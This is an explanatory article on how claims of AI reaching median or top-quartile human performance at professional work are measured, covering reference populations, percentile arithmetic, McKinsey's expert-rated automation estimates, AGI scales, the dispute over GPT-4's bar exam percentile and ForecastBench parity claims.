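# Has AI Reached Top-Quartile Human Performance at Professional Work? How the Claims Are Measured and What They Show

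## What it means to say AI performs at the median or in the top quartile

A parity claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system matches a stated level of human performance, such as that of the median professional or the best quarter of professionals. AI companies, consultancies, testing firms and academic researchers make these claims, and employers and governments use them to judge how much work AI could take over. Two claims with almost the same wording can be based on quite different measurements.

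Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, describes an accounting experiment by Mercor, a company that builds tests for AI systems. Mercor hired 12 junior accountants, all certified public accountants, with an average of about five and a half years of experience. Each completed four month-end closes, in which accountants settle a company's books for the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and produce a table of results. They scored about 37% on average, with individual results ranging from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Barton concludes that the leading AI models are now faster and more accurate than junior accountants, including the best of the twelve,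 on medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks.

Whether this makes Claude Opus 5 a "top-quartile accountant" depends on what the phrase means.

### Ranks, and the people behind them

The table below is invented. Eight accountants and one AI system each do the same four pieces of work, and an examiner marks every piece out of 100.

| | Ledger | Forecast | Memo | Client query | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
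| Accountant A | 94 | 84 | 78 | 96 | 88 |
| Accountant B | 88 | 74 | 70 | 96 | 82 |
| Accountant C | 86 | 72 | 70 | 92 | 80 |
| Accountant D | 84 | 70 | 68 | 90 | 78 |
| Accountant E | 82 | 70 | 66 | 86 | 76 |
| Accountant F | 60 | 40 | 36 | 24 | 40 |
| Accountant G | 44 | 30 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Accountant H | 34 | 22 | 18 | 14 | 22 |
| AI system | 90 | 76 | 74 | 20 | 65 |

A score's percentile rank is the percentage of people in a stated group who scored lower. Where scores tie, statisticians often count half of the tied people as scoring lower. The AI system averages 65, and three of the eight accountants average less, so its percentile rank is 37.5%. The median is the score that half of the group falls below, here 77, midway between D's and E's averages. The top quartile is the best-scoring quarter of the group, here accountants A and B. It starts at the 75th percentile, here 81, midway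 between B's and C's averages.

To say that an AI system performs at the median or in the top quartile is to rank it against a group of people, called the reference population, such as all junior accountants. Researchers can't test everyone in that population, so they recruit a sample and give it the same tasks as the AI. The sample's measured performance is the human baseline, and each recruit is a baseliner. Mercor's human baseline came from 12 baseliners.

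Changing the reference population can change the AI system's rank. If F, G and H turn out to be trainees and the examiner removes them from the table, the AI system still averages 65, but its percentile rank drops from 37.5% to zero.

Researchers who compare AI with people in general have chosen different populations. Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" scale uses skilled adults (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with the breadth of human ability). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the scale's upper grades: "competent" begins at the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a representative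 sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most people in such a sample have never closed a company's books, so a system could score well above their median on an accounting task and still be worse than nearly every accountant.

### Two readings of "top quartile"

"Top-quartile performance" can mean that a system reaches the 75th percentile, the score that gets a person into the best quarter. It can also mean that the system matches the average member of the best quarter, which is harder. In the table, the 75th percentile is 81 marks. The average for the best quarter is 85 (the mean of A's 88 and B's 82), which is higher than the scores of seven of the eight accountants.

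The gap is easy to work out for scores that follow a normal curve, the familiar bell shape. The 75th percentile lies 0.67 standard deviations above the mean (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). The average of everyone above a cut-off *z*, counted in standard deviations, is

φ(*z*) / (1 − Φ(*z*)),

where φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at the cut-off and 1 − Φ(*z*) is the share of people beyond it. For the best quarter that is 0.318 divided by 0.25, or about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. A score at that point has a percentile rank of about 90%. On a test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the two readings come to roughly 110 and 119 points.

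If "top quartile" means that AI reaches the cutoff for the best quarter of professionals, one professional in four still does better than the AI, but if it means that AI matches the average of that quarter, only about one in ten does. The one-in-ten figure assumes that performance follows a bell curve. In a field where a few people far outperform everyone else, the average of the best quarter is further above the cutoff. When the phrase isn't defined, readers should assume the weaker meaning, since the words guarantee only that.

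### Four statements that sound alike

The technical performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes AI capability as "surpassing human-level performance". That phrase is so broad that it could refer to at least four different findings, which support different conclusions in the invented table.

The AI in the table beats the human average by 65 marks to 62, but three weak accountants pull that average down, and the typical accountant scores far above 62. The same caution applies to real results. According to Barton, OpenAI's o3 model overtook the average accountant in Mercor's study in spring 2025. The accountants averaged 37%, with scores from 0% to about 90%, and we can't tell from those figures whether o3 had also overtaken half of them.

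Reporting the share of people the AI outranks would be less flattering, since that figure is 37.5%, below the median. Burnell and colleagues recommend this kind of measure. They propose testing people and AI on the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculating the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. They do this separately for ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, so that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another.

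Graders could instead compare the AI's work with each accountant's on each task and choose the piece they prefer. If they always prefer the piece with the higher mark, the AI wins 23 of the 32 comparisons, or 72%. This percentage does not reflect the size of each win or loss. The AI's two-mark win over accountant B on the forecast counts as much as its 76-mark loss to B on the client query. OpenAI's GDPval test of office work produces the same kind of figure. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that in September 2025, graders rated the output of the leading model of the time as good as or better than an expert's in 47.6% of cases. This win-or-tie rate does not mean that the model outranked 47.6% of experts.

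The last method is to count the tasks that the AI completes. Suppose a client accepts any work that scores at least 80 marks. The AI then completes one task in four, but the accountants reach 80 in only 11 of their 32 pieces of work, or 34%. The result depends heavily on the pass mark, since at 70 marks the AI completes three tasks in four.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that AI's success rate in real work depends on the quality required. Fortune (2026) reports that they scored AI output from 1 to 9, where 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or good enough to use without edits. Models from late 2025 reached a 7 in roughly 65% of tasks. The probability of reaching a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50% at any task length.

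The best-known count of completed tasks is probably the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects such as graphic design, data analysis and architectural drawing. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines its "automation rate" as the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the work a client paid a professional to do. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index's 240 projects on 10 November 2026, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* This is very fast progress, but it does not place the model at the 41st percentile of freelancers, because the index compares the AI with one professional per project and does not measure how often a second freelancer would have matched the first. Welingelichte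 Kringen points out that the score is not a share of all remote work, since the index leaves out conversations with clients and assignments that run for months.

### From a task to an occupation

All four statements concern tasks, and an occupation is made up of many tasks. *Agents, robots, and us*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, breaks about 800 occupations down into some 2,000 activities and assesses which of them existing technology could perform. It concludes that machines could in theory take over activities that fill about 57% of US work hours. The institute says this is not a forecast of job losses. The automatable hours are spread across occupations that also include other work.

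Its main example is radiology. AI has become good at reading medical images, yet the number of radiologists grew by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while adopting hundreds of AI models. Employment figures are weak evidence about skill, because demand for scans may have grown faster than AI could save labour. But they show that AI can become good at an occupation's most visible task without replacing the people who do the job.

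Mercor's study has the same limit, which Barton acknowledges. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and hadn't spent months getting to know the company. The tasks did not involve talking to clients or working out what to ask them. An AI system that scores 100% on four month-end closes has shown that it can do month-end closes when somebody else has defined the problem and gathered the files.

Generalizing from a narrow test is much less safe with AI than with people. A candidate who does very well on three accounting exam papers will usually do respectably on a fourth, because people who are good at one part of a trade tend to be good at the rest. The AI system in the table outranks seven of the eight accountants on the ledger, the forecast and the memo, which puts it in the top quartile on those three tasks, but it outranks only two of them on the client query.

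Researchers call this unevenness "jagged", a term from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The experiment used GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so its results don't describe current models. On 18 product-development tasks, consultants with GPT-4 finished more of the work, faster and to a higher standard than those without. On a business case of comparable difficulty, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the correct recommendation, against 60% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would struggle, and they measured people using AI rather than AI alone. The experiment therefore shows that using GPT-4 could make consultants less accurate on some tasks, but not how common such tasks were.

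Much newer figures show a similar spread within one line of work. In an assessment that runs to October 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its AI agents complete its own researchers' tasks without human help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 79% for monitoring a model's training and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

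Part of the explanation is that people judge difficulty by their own limits. A month-end close with a dozen hard-to-spot requirements is hard for a person, who gets tired and overlooks things, but searching files and following detailed instructions exactly are among the things current models do best, as Barton notes. Other failures follow no pattern a user would recognise. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) observes that small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a success into a failure, and that a model that performs very well on average can still be hard to use productively if nobody can tell where it will go wrong. The deeper causes are still unclear. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces some of a small network's failures on an artificial two-step problem to its patchy grasp of the first step. The paper points out that in large systems, researchers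 rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the system carries them out.

### Questions to put to a parity claim

1. Did anyone measure the performance, or did experts estimate it, as they did for McKinsey's ratings of AI against median and top-quartile workers?
2. Who were the people, and which reference population do they stand for?
3. Was the work a set of exam questions, a self-contained assignment or a whole project, and how did the testers choose it?
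4. Did the people and the AI have the same instructions, tools, time and marking?
5. How many people took part, and how precise a rank can a sample of that size support?
6. If graders compared finished work, did they know which piece came from the AI, and how did they count ties?
7. Which occupation does the claim concern, and how much of that occupation did the tasks cover?

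## Ratings by expert opinion: where the top-quartile claim began

Much of the talk about top-quartile AI goes back to a McKinsey forecast based on expert opinion. In *What's the future of generative AI?*, a set of charts for general readers, McKinsey predicted that generative AI would reach median human performance in most technical capabilities by the end of this decade. It would compete with the top 25% of people at "any and all" of the tasks before 2040. In some cases this was 40 years sooner than experts had previously thought.

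The forecast comes from a method that the McKinsey Global Institute set out in January 2017 in *A Future That Works*. The institute updated its estimates in June 2023 in *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* and again in its November 2025 report on agents and robots.

### From an occupation to a percentage

The institute starts with US government databases of what people do at work. In the 2023 version, its researchers split about 850 occupations into about 2,100 activities. A shop assistant, for example, greets customers, answers questions about products, takes payments and keeps the shop tidy. Each is a separate activity, and many activities are part of more than one occupation.

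The researchers then consider 18 capabilities that work can call for. Some are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, planning, creativity and retrieving information. Others concern language, the senses, movement, and recognising and expressing emotion. For every activity, each capability has one of four levels: not required, required at a below-median human level, required at the median, or required at the level of the top quartile. The 2,100 activities and 18 capabilities produce about 38,000 ratings, which an algorithm assigns by looking for keywords in the activity descriptions.

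Next, the institute surveys experts on when technology will reach each level of each capability. The experts disagree, so the institute works with an early and a late scenario. An activity counts as automatable once technology has reached the required level in every capability that the activity needs. Suppose activity *j* takes up *h*ⱼ hours of work, and *A*ⱼ is 1 if technology meets all its requirements and 0 if it doesn't. The automatable share of work is then

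Σ *h*ⱼ*A*ⱼ / Σ *h*ⱼ.

The table below uses invented levels and dates for one of the shop assistant's activities, answering questions about products.

| Capability | Level required | Early scenario | Late scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | Median | 2023 | 2026 |
| Retrieving information | Median | 2015 | 2018 |
| Sensing emotions | Below median | 2024 | 2030 |

This activity becomes automatable only when the last capability it needs is available, which happens in 2024 in the early scenario and in 2030 in the late one. A 2026 estimate of AI's "current" potential would therefore include these hours in the early scenario but not in the late one. This is why even an estimate of what technology can do today is given as a range.

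The four levels rate individual capabilities, not professionals. Suppose an operation requires top-quartile manual dexterity, compared with people in general. Most surgeons probably have that, because people with clumsy hands rarely become surgeons. A robot with top-quartile dexterity would be about as dexterous as an ordinary surgeon, but it might still be unable to operate. Similarly, an AI system could reach the top quartile in understanding language and still be a poor lawyer.

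### Why the estimates moved

In 2017 the institute estimated that technology could automate about half of all working hours. In June 2023 it raised the figure to between 60% and 70%. Both estimates are now out of date, but the reason for the increase shows how the method works.

Much of the change came from a revised estimate for natural language understanding. The institute had previously given 2027 as the earliest year in which technology might match the median person at this, and the 2023 update moved that year to 2023. According to the update, activities that need this capability take up about a quarter of all working time. An activity counts toward the total only if technology can meet all its requirements, so the 2027 date had kept many of those hours out even where technology met the other requirements.

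The McKinsey Global Institute's latest headline figure, 57% of US work hours, is lower than its 2023 global figure of 60% to 70%, mostly because it comes from the institute's less optimistic "late" scenario. The early scenario gives 65% for the United States and 60% to 70% for the world, the same global range as in 2023. The institute's edition for ten European countries also charts the late scenario.

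Of the 57 percentage points, 44 are for "agents", the institute's word for any technology that does non-physical work, and 13 are for robots. The estimate includes technologies that engineers have demonstrated only in a laboratory. It excludes cost, regulation and the time companies take to adopt a technology, which the institute treats separately.

The 2025 estimate still compares technology with the human proficiency that each task requires. The institute's glossary describes capabilities as "assessed based on human levels of performance required to perform work activities". It doesn't define a median or top-quartile level, or specify whose performance sets the standard, a choice that can greatly change a rank. The 57% figure is therefore not evidence that AI performs like a top-quartile worker. Even under the four levels used in 2017, an hour of work could count as automatable because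 it required only below-median ability.

The 2025 figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much the result depends on the experts' view of social and emotional skill. Non-physical work takes up 65% of US work hours. The institute's chart implies that about 23 of those 65 percentage points require social or emotional capabilities and 42 don't. Agents could do the work in about 36 of the 42 points (86%), but only 8 of the 23 (35%).

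If the experts decided that AI already had all the social and emotional skill that work requires, up to 15 more points of non-physical work would count as automatable. The total could rise from 57% to 72% without any change in the technology. The increase would be smaller if some of that work also needed other abilities that AI lacks. Researchers have tested AI on some social skills directly, and their results would support this part of the estimate better than a survey.

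### What expert ratings can establish

The institute's percentages show what a group of technology experts believed at a certain date, and how many working hours would be affected if those experts were right. The institute produced them without testing any person or model.

Expert ratings are useful because nobody could run enough tests to replace them. Repeating Mercor's accounting study, with its 12 baseliners, for each of 2,100 activities would take thousands of workers and a lot of money, and many of the activities are physical. The institute's method covers almost the whole economy and treats every occupation the same way, so readers can compare how exposed different kinds of work look.

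Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the tests available for metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests that do exist are public, so an AI system may have seen the answers during training. Until there are better tests, anyone making an estimate that covers these abilities has to use judgement.

The first weaknesses are in how the work is described. An algorithm that relies on keywords may give "review contracts" and "review timesheets" similar ratings, although the first can take years of legal training. The institute also decides which capabilities an activity needs by looking at how people do it now, which can make a job look harder to automate than it is. For example, a cashier uses eyesight, hands and a little conversation to take a payment, but an online shop takes payments without any of them.

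Splitting an occupation into activities can cause the opposite mistake, because a system might meet the requirements of every activity and still lose track of a project that combines them. The institute puts accountants, software developers and lawyers in a group of occupations where agents could do most of the future work. The group employs about 30% of US workers. The institute's report also describes a regional bank that used AI agents to modernise an application. Each developer directed 15 to 20 agents and checked their work, and early results showed "up to 70 percent code accuracy". The bank expects agents to reduce the human hours on the full project by up to half, but the developers still had to plan the work and find the errors. One pilot isn't enough to judge how good agents are at software in general, and coding agents have improved since 2025. But the pilot does show that people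 may still do a good part of the work that counts as automatable in theory.

The ratings also share their errors. A single expert judgement about logical reasoning, for example, applies to every activity that requires logical reasoning, so a mistake in that judgement affects hundreds of activities at once. Adding more occupations doesn't help, because these errors don't cancel out as many of the errors in thousands of independent guesses would.

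Technology experts also have to judge both what machines can do and what a median or top-quartile person can do, and they are probably better at the first. An engineer who builds language models may have little idea how well the median insurance clerk reads a policy, and the method includes no measurement that would correct a wrong guess.

Experts have brought a date forward by 40 years between one survey and the next, so "before 2040" is a loose guide. This is not a reason to expect AI to arrive later than they now forecast. The large revision of 2023 moved the forecast earlier because experts had previously expected too little, and Mercor's 2026 result in accounting suggests that progress in some kinds of work has been faster than the 2023 forecast implied.

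### Later scales and the people they name

Several groups have since proposed scales that say more clearly whom AI should match. They have chosen very different people.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) ranks AI systems against adults who have the relevant skill. To grade a system's English writing, for example, one would compare it only with the writing of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids crediting a system for beating people who can't do the task, but the paper doesn't specify how much skill someone needs to be in the comparison group. The researchers placed ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals in the grade below the 50th percentile for general ability. They relied on judgement because they had no agreed set of tests for this. Newer models have long since replaced those systems.

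In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to replace that judgement with measurement. They would test ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning and holding back an impulse), problem solving and social cognition. For each, they want a range of tasks that developers haven't seen and an independent party has checked. The tasks should include some that are easy for people and hard for AI, and they should vary in format, because a quirk in one format can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the faculty.

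The human sample is drawn from adults with at least an upper secondary education, a much broader group than skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues warn that such tests can't replace trying out a system on the work it will do. The framework is also still a plan, and the paper's three example profiles describe hypothetical systems.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), compares AI with a "well-educated adult", a standard that is harder to define. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and several kinds of memory, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. These are shares of the points available, not percentile ranks. The total can also hide a serious gap. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing new memories would score 90%, although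 a person who couldn't form new memories would struggle in almost any job.

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published AI capability indicators that use five-level scales instead of percentiles. Experts rate AI in nine areas, such as language, creativity, vision and social interaction, and the top level stands for full human equivalence. They put AI mostly at levels two and three, but they were judging systems from late 2024, so the ratings are out of date. The indicators rely on expert judgement, as McKinsey's method does, but differ in describing what a system at each level can do, which gives outsiders something to check.

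The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters about the future, sets the strictest standard of the group. Its question about AGI in 2026 concerns AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with lawyers in law and accountants in accounting, so beating people who never learned the job doesn't count.

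### Above the median in everything

Some of these standards also require AI to reach a certain rank in many abilities at once, which is much harder than reaching it in one, for people as well as for AI.

By definition, half of all people are above the median in any one ability. If ten abilities were independent, so that being good at one said nothing about the others, the share of people above the median in all ten would be

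(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

About one person in a thousand would qualify. For the top quartile in all ten, the share would be (1/4)¹⁰, or about one person in a million.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do better than average on others, which makes all-round strength more common than it would be if abilities were independent. A correlation measures how strongly two scores are linked. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together exactly. The table shows the effect if every pair of abilities has the same correlation and scores follow a bell curve.

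| Correlation between abilities | Above the median in all ten | In the top quartile in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 27 | about 1 in 370 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | about 1 in 68 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |

The figure of 1 in 11 assumes a correlation of 0.5, which lets us treat each score as the sum of two equally important parts, one shared by all ten abilities and one specific to that ability. If the median is set at zero, a person is above the median in all ten when the shared part is large enough to outweigh the worst of the ten separate parts. The chance of this is the same as the chance that the first of 11 random numbers drawn from the same bell curve is the largest, which is 1 in 11.

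Scores on tests of different mental abilities plausibly have a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5. If so, between 4% and 9% of people are above the median in all ten. A system that reached this standard would have more even strengths than at least nine people in ten.

Burnell and colleagues write that such a system can match at least half of the human sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but it is a different half each time. If a system scores exactly at the median in all ten faculties, and people's scores in each pair of faculties have a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 is worse than the system at everything and one in 11 is better at everything. The other nine, or 82% of people, are better at some things and worse at others. If the faculties were independent, that middle group would include 99.8% of people.

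The same arithmetic applies at the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues consider a system at that level in all ten faculties able to match almost anyone in the sample. If the faculties were independent, nearly 10% of people (1 − 0.99¹⁰) would still beat a system exactly at that level in at least one faculty. Correlation between the faculties would make this group smaller.

McKinsey's phrase "any and all" sets a higher standard than the ratings behind it. The experts gave separate dates for 18 capabilities, and the top quarter of people in creativity is not the same group as the top quarter in dexterity. If the capabilities were independent, about one person in 69 billion (4¹⁸) would be in the top quartile in all of them, and only about 8 billion people are alive. Correlation would make such people less rare, but a system that met that standard would still be far better all round than a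 typical top-quartile worker. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is even more demanding, since no one is among the best tenth of professionals in every desk job.

These standards can also make AI look worse than it is. Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the median in even one faculty as a sign of significant weakness, but at a correlation of 0.5 between faculties, ten people in 11 have at least one such score. Most of these people do their jobs without difficulty, partly because they choose work that suits them. How much a low score matters for an AI system depends on how far below the median it is and whether the job needs that ability. A person in the 40th percentile for memory can keep track of a client's affairs for years, while a system that starts each conversation with no record of the last one cannot, even if it reasons better than nearly everyone.

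## Choosing the people AI is ranked against

The standards in the previous section compare AI with groups ranging from educated adults to the top tenth of a profession. Tests of actual systems also compare AI with exam candidates and contest entrants. A high rank means something different in each group.

| Reference population | What a high rank shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | The system does better than most people would | Whether it beats anyone who does this work for a living |
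| Educated adults | It does better than most people who could have trained for the work | Whether it beats those who did train |
| Exam candidates | It would do well at that sitting of the exam | How it compares with the candidates who qualify |
| Licensed practitioners | It beats most people who may do the job | Whether it beats those who specialise in the problem |
| Specialists | It beats most of the people a practitioner would consult | How it does outside their specialty |
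| Contest entrants | It beats most of the people who chose to enter | How good the people who stayed away are |

The same score usually ranks lower against each successive group in the first five rows. Contest entrants have no fixed place in this order because some contests attract beginners and others attract only the best in the world.

### The people who take part

Researchers rarely get a random sample of the group they want to compare AI with. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that human baselines in AI research often come from whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers (people who do small paid jobs online).

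Such samples can make AI's rank misleadingly low or high. Graduate students do better than most adults on reasoning questions, so AI ranks lower against them than it would against the public. Crowdworkers paid a fixed fee per task earn more by hurrying, which lowers the human score and raises AI's rank. If some of them paste the questions into a chatbot, the human baseline partly measures another AI system.

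A company that recruits from its own pool of contractors may get people who are stronger or weaker than the occupation as a whole. Its entry tests keep out weak applicants, but the busiest and best-paid professionals have little reason to sign up, and outsiders usually can't tell which effect is larger. Suppose scores in an occupation follow a bell curve, the contractors' scores are equally spread out, and an AI system is at the occupation's median. The system would rank at the 31st percentile among contractors who average half a standard deviation above the occupation, and at the 69th among contractors who average half a standard deviation below it. With the weaker pool, a system at only the 57th percentile of the occupation could reach the contractors' top quartile.

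The choice of pool matters most when the AI scores in the middle, and less when the AI beats everyone in it, as Claude Opus 5 did in Mercor's accounting study.

### GPT-4's "90th percentile" on the bar exam

The best-documented dispute about a reference population concerns a claim from March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. Most US states require law graduates to pass a bar exam before they can practise. GPT-4 took the Uniform Bar Exam, a 12-hour test that many states share. Half of its 400 points are for 200 multiple-choice questions, and half are for six essays and two practical tasks that come with their own legal documents.

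*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against an average of 68% for human candidates. The model scored 297 points in total, or 298 by OpenAI's count. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273, so it passed comfortably in all of them.

Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) traced the percentile to a footnote in the March 2023 draft of the paper. The exam's designers don't publish the distribution of scores, so the researchers had used a percentile chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which at the time ran its own, similar exam. Two institutions connected with Katz then ranked the multiple-choice result differently. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* put a score of 75% in the 90th percentile, while Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center collaborate on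 GPT-4 evaluation paper* put the same score in the top 15%.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, showed how much using the February chart had raised GPT-4's percentile. States hold the exam in July and February, and many February candidates are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates (60%) had taken the exam before. Repeat takers do much worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time takers. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. A score of 270, enough to pass in most states, was higher than 58% of the February group's scores but only 37% of the July group's. GPT-4's score was close to the 90th percentile on the February chart and at about the 68th on the July chart.

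The July group also includes repeat takers, about 23% of candidates nationally. Martínez wanted to leave them out, but no official chart covers first-time takers alone, so he estimated a bell curve for them. Their published average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. The examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled that figure to get an average total of 287.6. For the spread, he used the pass mark and pass rate in New York. If we know what share of people fall below a certain score, only one standard deviation fits:

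σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*.

Here *x* is the pass mark, μ is the average, and *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with the same share of people below it as the pass mark. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, which puts it at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers.

To compare the model with people who had passed, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. If *F*(*s*) is the share of first-time takers below a score *s*, and *c* is the pass mark, the percentile rank among those who passed is

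(*F*(*s*) − *F*(*c*)) / (1 − *F*(*c*)).

About 31% of first-time takers score below 270 and 62% score below 298. Among those who score 270 or higher, the share below 298 is therefore (0.62 − 0.31) / 0.69, or 45%. Martínez gives 48% in his abstract but 45% in his results. The 45% figure appears to be correct, because his conversion table reaches 48% only at a score of 300.

| GPT-4's percentile rank among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
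|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | about 95 | about 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The 15th percentile for written work is the least certain of these estimates. Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. But candidates pass on their total score, so a strong multiple-choice result can make up for weak essays. He concedes that the assumption is implausible but expects the errors on the two halves to balance out, which they probably don't. If scores on the two halves have a correlation of 0.7, GPT-4's written score is nearer the 20th percentile of people who passed, while its multiple-choice rank hardly changes.

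The written score itself may be too high. Two members of Katz's team, a law professor and a practising attorney, marked the answers by comparing them with good answers that state bars had published. Martínez objects that the two reported no official marking guide or training as bar examiners, and that they didn't at first mark the work blind. Katz's team acknowledges that it could not reproduce the official process, but says that the marking was conservative and that colleagues who saw samples gave the same scores or higher ones. Small changes in the score move the rank a long way. Nine fewer points would drop GPT-4's written work from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers.

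Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th-percentile figure. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set later students back. Neither point deals with the repeat takers in the February group.

The right group depends on the claim. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as recommending first-time takers in general, and people who pass if the claim is about lawyers. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 scored a little below the median overall and far below it in writing, which is closer to lawyers' daily work. Even among people who pass, most are new to the profession. They also gain almost nothing from scoring above the pass mark, so they have little reason to try, and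 beating them is weaker evidence of skill than beating people who were trying for the highest score.

### Specialists in their own field

Experienced specialists are a stricter comparison, but a general test can be unfair to them. A virologist who has spent 20 years on influenza may know little about herpesviruses. A model trained on text about both could outscore her on a general virology test without matching her knowledge of influenza.

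The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses, compares a model's score with each expert's score on the same questions, all from that expert's own field. The testers then calculate the share of experts whom the model beats.

Suppose one expert gets 9 of 30 influenza questions right, and another gets 15 of 30 on herpesviruses. A model scores 12 on the first set and 14 on the second. Its average is higher than the experts', 43% against 40%, but it beats only one of them. If a model beats most experts under this method, its developer can claim it outranks most specialists on questions in their own specialties.

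### The public and the superforecasters

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, asks AI and two very different groups of people for the probabilities of future events. The groups are the general public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events. According to Epoch AI, the test has two types of question. "Market" questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and "dataset" questions come from databases of things like share prices and economic statistics.

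Superforecasters are much better than ordinary forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

AI therefore passed the two groups at different times. When the institute published *How well can large language models predict the future?* in 2025, a commenter pointed out that almost every leading model from six months earlier already beat the public's median forecast. Superforecasters still led on every type of question in March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. In between, whether AI forecast better than people depended on which group it was compared with.

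In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this second gap had probably closed too. Several models were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, meaning the data could not show that either group was better.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is reasonable. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answering new questions. The institute has to estimate statistically how the two would compare on the same questions, and that estimate becomes less reliable as the human results get older. Collecting new human results would raise a different problem. Top forecasters now use AI in their research, so a 2026 baseline might measure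 people with AI rather than people alone.

The benchmark also compares a single model with the median forecast of a group, which is harder to beat than the forecasts of a typical member. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three events all happen, and each of three forecasters gives one event a 90% chance, another 80% and the third 30%, with each event getting one forecast at each level. Every forecaster has a Brier score of 0.18, but the median forecast for each event is 80%, which scores 0.04. A model that ties with the superforecasters' median is therefore probably better than most individual superforecasters.

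On market questions, parity may mean less than it seems. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. Someone who copied the price would have done about as well as either, so these questions do little to show who has the better judgement.

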